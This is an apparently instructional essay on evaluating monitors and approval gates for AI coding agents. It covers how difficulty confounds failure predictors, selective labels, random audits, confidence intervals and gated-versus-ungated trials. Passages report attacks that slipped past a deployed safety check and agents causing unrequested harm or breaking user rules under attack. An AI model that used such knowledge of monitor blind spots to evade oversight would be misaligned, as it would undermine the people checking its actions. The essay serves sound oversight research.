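When an alarm made coding agents start again from scratch, their success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The alarm may have picked out hard tasks rather than runs that had gone wrong, and a second attempt at a hard task would usually fail too. A high AUROC on recorded runs doesn't rule this out. Recorded runs can also be misleading because the gate keeps some outcomes out of the record, or because the runs contain too few errors.

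### Hard tasks and bad runs

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% of its attempts at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Outcomes are otherwise random, so nothing the agent does during a run helps predict whether it will succeed. A score based only on whether the task is hard still has an AUROC of 0.90 across all runs, because 90% of the failures are on hard tasks and 90% of the successes are on easy ones. But it gives every run of the same task the same risk, so its AUROC within a task is 0.50.

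An overseer who restarted runs based on this score would gain nothing. Out of 100 runs, the score flags the 50 on hard tasks. On average, five of those 50 would succeed if left alone, the same number as if they were restarted.

Shi and Assunção looked for the same pattern in 3,492 real runs, in which seven models each tried once to fix up to 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They trained predictors on the text of unfinished runs and compared them with two scores calculated without using the run: the share of 16 other models that had failed the task, and the model's own failure rate on other tasks. The table covers the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps.

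| Score | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, different models on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task for other models | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Text of the last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Text of the whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In the first column, 99.66% of the comparisons between a failed and a successful run involve two different tasks, so the score depends almost entirely on recognising hard tasks. The predictors could have reached the 0.60 and 0.61 in the second column by recognising from the text which model wrote each run, without learning anything else about the runs. When the weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed, they ranked the pair correctly only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the predictors' scores to the task's difficulty and the model's identity brought no measurable gain in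 any of the 18 versions tested.

Most of these predictors were simple text classifiers, so a better one might find more. The difficulty score is useful only as a point of comparison, since an overseer rarely has 16 other models' results on the same task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because the same model attempted the same task several times. (Assunção is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.) In about 80,000 runs by three Llama models, a predictor that read the first five turns had an AUROC of 0.69 overall but only 0.54 between runs of the same task. After 20 turns, the figures were 0.75 and 0.65. In 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through the first 20 turns.

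Across 17 other models, failures tended to be harder to predict in more capable models (correlation of −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A monitor that works on the current agent may therefore stop working after an upgrade to a more capable model.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found a simpler source of inflated results. One published monitor reads the first quarter of each run, but nobody can tell where that quarter ends until the run is over, and a run's final length helps to predict failure. The monitor's AUROC was 0.63 when it read the first quarter and 0.57 when it read up to a fixed turn, which gave it about the same amount of text.

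### When difficulty is enough

A score can help an overseer choose which results to check even if it reflects only the kind of task. Suppose the three groups in B-recalibrated were three kinds of task, and the score contained no other information about individual actions. A gate with a p_t of 5% would still send the same 300 actions to review and catch the same 93 errors. But a table of the three error rates would give the same result, so the monitor would be unnecessary. And if the agent later worked only on tasks of the middle kind, every action would have a 15% risk, and the score could no longer help the overseer choose which ones to check.

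Estimates of difficulty can also help an operator decide which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, an agent solved 53 of 500 tasks when it attempted them in order, and 162 when software chose the tasks using another model's success rates and the agent's results so far. This is a favourable case, because the software was also given the average number of tokens each task used.

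Stopping unpromising runs requires information about the run itself. In a test with a second model, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, but these differences could be due to chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that such a monitor would need a within-task AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 to be worthwhile, depending on the budget, but the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

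Handing a task to another model raises a similar problem. In Shi and Assunção's data, the best of seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks, while 86.8% were solved by at least one of them. Part of any such gap comes from having more attempts rather than from picking the right model. If model A has a 70% chance of solving each task and model B has a 60% chance, B is never the better choice, but trying both solves 88% of tasks. Trying A twice solves 91%. The ten-point gap in the data was no larger than chance would produce, and choosing a model for each task in advance gained only 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.9. A fair test of a handover should therefore give the original model the same number of attempts.

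### Outcomes that a gate hides

A working gate's logs record what happened when it let actions through, but not what would have happened if it had allowed the ones it blocked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released.

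Suppose a software gate blocks every action that B-recalibrated rates above 5%. The log then contains outcomes for only 700 of the 1,000 invented actions, all with a stated risk of 1%. Because these actions share one score, the AUROC calculated from the log is 0.5, which makes the gate look worthless even though it stopped 93 errors. The log would be the same if all 300 blocked actions had been harmless.

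A gate that sends flagged actions to a person leaves the opposite gap. Reviewers judge every flagged action, but an error in an unflagged action is found only if someone notices the damage.

Missing outcomes also affect the next version of the score. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a model that the payment company Stripe used to block card fraud. A replacement trained a year later, with the same method and the same amount of data, did much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model, whose blocks had changed the data available for training, rather than to fraudsters adapting. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case for agents. If a score wrongly rates an action as not worth running, the action never runs, so no outcome corrects the score.

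### Random audits

Stripe's remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above the cut-off. Stripe allows 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the flagged group contains an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below the cut-off, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Counting each allowed payment only once would give 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

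A refined version allows more payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each allowed payment is then weighted by one divided by its chance of being allowed. The company lets through some fraud it could have stopped, and letting through less makes the estimate less certain.

Letting an agent delete a live database is too dangerous a way to check whether the gate was right to block it. An evaluator can instead run the blocked action on a copy, or ask people what it would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes the second approach for patients whose treatment decisions left their chances of recovery unknown. Experts' guesses are weaker evidence than observed outcomes, and the study separates the cases that rely on guesses from those with known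 outcomes.

Checking a random share of the actions that a gate lets through avoids this danger. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that uses these spot checks. The gate sends every decision with a confidence score below a threshold for review, plus a random share of the rest, and adjusts the threshold so that missed errors stay at a chosen fraction of all errors.

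Suppose the target is to miss 10% of errors, and the gate spot-checks 5% of the confident decisions. An error found in a spot check raises the confidence threshold by 17 steps, because it stands for 20 errors, 19 of which go unreviewed. An error found in a routine review lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step. These adjustments balance when routine reviews find 170 errors for every one found in a spot check, so that 19 of 190 errors, or 10%, are missed.

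The method works even if the scores are badly calibrated, although better scores save more reviews. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the missed fraction differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η is the size of one step, γ is the share of spot checks and n is the expected number of errors. With a step of 0.01 and 5% spot checks, the limit is 120/n. After 12,000 errors, that is one percentage point. After 100 errors it says nothing. The limit covers the worst case, and the method did better in tests. On two sets of safety judgements with roughly 2,100 and 290 errors, the missed fraction stayed near the target, though two refined versions slightly exceeded it on the smaller set. If errors are rare, a variant limits missed errors as a share of all decisions instead, and its guarantee improves with the number of decisions. Both versions assume that a review always finds the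 error.

To test that assumption, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad actions into what reviewers see, much as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. This measures how many planted errors reviewers catch, but not how often the agent makes mistakes of its own or whether the score would flag them.

### Too few errors

Spot checks often miss rare errors. A 5% sample of the 700 low-risk actions is 35 actions, and about 70% of such samples would contain no errors. After 35 checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%.

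Seven errors in 700 actions is a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.1%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a team with a 2% risk threshold, even checking all 700 actions doesn't quite settle whether the group can skip review.

Lower thresholds need much larger samples. If a check of n actions finds no errors, the upper limit for the error rate is roughly 3/n. The threshold for deleting a file that has no backup is 0.2%, so an evaluator would need about 1,500 checked deletions with no errors to support it.

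Published figures for deployed checks are also imprecise because they come from small samples. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reports for auto mode corresponds to about nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, which gives a confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

Counting actions can also overstate how much evidence there is. If all seven errors came from one run that went off course, the sample contains one mishap instead of seven independent ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping whole groups of runs. They repeatedly draw new samples from their data, each time including or omitting all of one model's runs of a task together, and measure how much the result varies.

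### Intervals for net benefit

An interval for the error rate among unflagged actions gives an interval for net benefit. The table shows the results of putting both ends of the error-rate interval into Hoessly's formula for a gate's advantage over reviewing everything.

| Score and threshold | Error rate among unflagged actions | Gain over reviewing everything | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
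| B-recalibrated, p_t = 5% | 1.0% | 0.029 | 0.022 to 0.034 |
| B-recalibrated, p_t = 2% | 1.0% | 0.007 | −0.0004 to 0.011 |
| C, p_t = 5% | 4.6% | 0.004 | −0.011 to 0.017 |

One thousand actions are more than enough to show that B-recalibrated beats reviewing everything at 5%, but too few to show that C does. With the same error rates, it would take about 10,000 actions for the interval for C to exclude zero.

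These are intervals for the difference between two strategies. According to the 2023 paper *Decision curve analysis*, it is misleading to draw a separate band around each decision curve and look for overlap, because the curves rise and fall together. A sample that happens to contain fewer errors lowers both.

The paper also argues that statistical significance is the wrong test for choosing between strategies. Someone who has to catch a train should choose a bus that arrives in time on 70% of days over one that does so on 67%, even if the difference could be due to chance, because they have to take one of them. In a hypothetical study of 600 men, using a model avoids nine biopsies per 100 men at a threshold of 10%, but the confidence interval for its gain just includes zero. At a threshold of 5%, even 250,000 men would probably not be enough for a significant result, so requiring one would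 keep useful models out of clinics.

Others put more weight on the interval. The paper quotes an editorial by Kerr, Marsh and Janes, who say that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) leaves the choice to the user, but notes that risk-averse people may want more data before changing an established practice.

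If people already review every action, they can wait another month before switching on the confidence gate, and each review in that time adds a labelled case. The only drawback is doing reviews that the gate would have saved. If the agent runs without any checks, waiting lets more errors through, so the best current estimate of the gate's effect is a good enough reason to switch it on.

How long to wait can be calculated. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a sample size based on either the chance that the study will identify the best strategy or the value of information, which is the net benefit that better knowledge is expected to add. In the paper's case study of a COVID-19 model, the value-of-information approach required far fewer patients than estimating calibration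 precisely did.

Suppose C is the only score available and p_t is 5%. An overseer with no prior opinion should think it about 73% likely that C beats reviewing everything. Knowing for certain whether it does would raise expected net benefit by about 0.001, which is worth 21 reviews per 1,000 future actions. If the agent will take only 10,000 more actions, that comes to 210 reviews, and labelling another 1,000 actions isn't worth the effort. If the agent will take a million, it comes to about 21,000 reviews, so labelling a larger sample is probably worthwhile.

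### Thresholds that fit one sample

Trying many cut-offs on the same data will usually turn up one that looks good by luck. Suppose an evaluator splits the 1,000 invented actions at random into 20 groups of 50. Each group has a true error rate of about 10%, so none should skip review if the limit is 5%. But a group of 50 has roughly a one in nine chance of having two errors or fewer, so about two of the 20 groups will appear safe. Searching through types of action, times of day or score ranges carries the same risk.

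The remedy is to choose the cut-off on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another. All actions from a task should go into the same set, since they resemble each other. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this when they tested stopping runs early, using 250 tasks to set the alarm and another 250 to measure the result.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the check in auto mode. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Because Anthropic couldn't adjust the check to this second set, the improvement probably extends to other attacks of the same kind. All the attacks were synthetic, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the check catches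 an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Agents with and without the gate

Labelled actions can show which errors a gate would flag, but not what the agent does after it blocks an action. Measuring that requires running the agent with and without the gate.

Comparing users who chose different settings gives weak evidence of a setting's effect. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose a different mode for risky work. The comparison also leaves out every session that wasn't flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the 2.4% would be lower without auto mode being any safer.

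Running both versions on the same tasks controls for difficulty but not for chance. Shi and Assunção's hypothetical agent would get different results in two ungated runs of the same task 18% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the second run would on average succeed on nine tasks that failed the first time and fail on nine that succeeded, so the recovery and disruption rates would both be 18% without any intervention. Those rates are close to the 17% and 19% measured for Qwen on HotpotQA, so chance may account for some of the changes there. Running the ungated agent twice shows how many outcomes change without intervention.

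Hossain and colleagues reduced this noise when they tested their system as an automatic gate. They gave each pair of runs the same steps up to the first critical action, then kept the gate on in one run and off in the other. Half the runs contained an attack meant to make the agent break the user's rules.

| Agent's model | Gate | Unsafe effects in 120 attacked runs | Tasks completed in 120 harmless runs |
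|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

The gate prevented 46 unsafe effects for one model and 51 for the other, and each model completed four fewer harmless tasks. Attacks are much rarer in real use than in this test. If 1% of runs contained an attack, the gate would be worth using as long as an unsafe effect was more than eight or nine times as bad as an unfinished task.

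A count of successes and harms can still leave out how much work people did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed them to review 29.6%.

### A test in order

An overseer can combine these precautions in six steps.

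1. State the costs before seeing any results. For each type of action, the people affected should say how many reviews an uncaught error is worth, and how bad it is to spoil a right action.
2. Turn those answers into a range of risk thresholds. Then fix the score and the cut-off using tasks that will play no part in the test.
3. Let the gate record its decisions silently while people still review everything, so that no outcomes are missing. Over the chosen range, compare its net benefit with reviewing everything, reviewing nothing, and a plain table of error rates by type of task. If the score doesn't beat the table, it has probably learned only which tasks are hard.
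4. Run the agent with and without the gate on the same tasks, and run the ungated version twice. If the gate triggers retries or handovers, allow the ungated agent as many attempts. Where tasks can't be repeated, assign them to the two versions at random.
5. Count lasting harms, unfinished tasks, spoiled actions and minutes of review in both versions, and weigh them by the costs from the first step. Report an interval for the difference, calculated over whole tasks.
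6. Keep spot-checking a random share of unreviewed actions, and repeat the test when the model, its tools or its work changes. Anthropic's published tests of auto mode covered Claude Code. In October 2026 the company announced that the same kind of check would become the default in most Claude apps, where both the actions and the cost of a mistake may be different.
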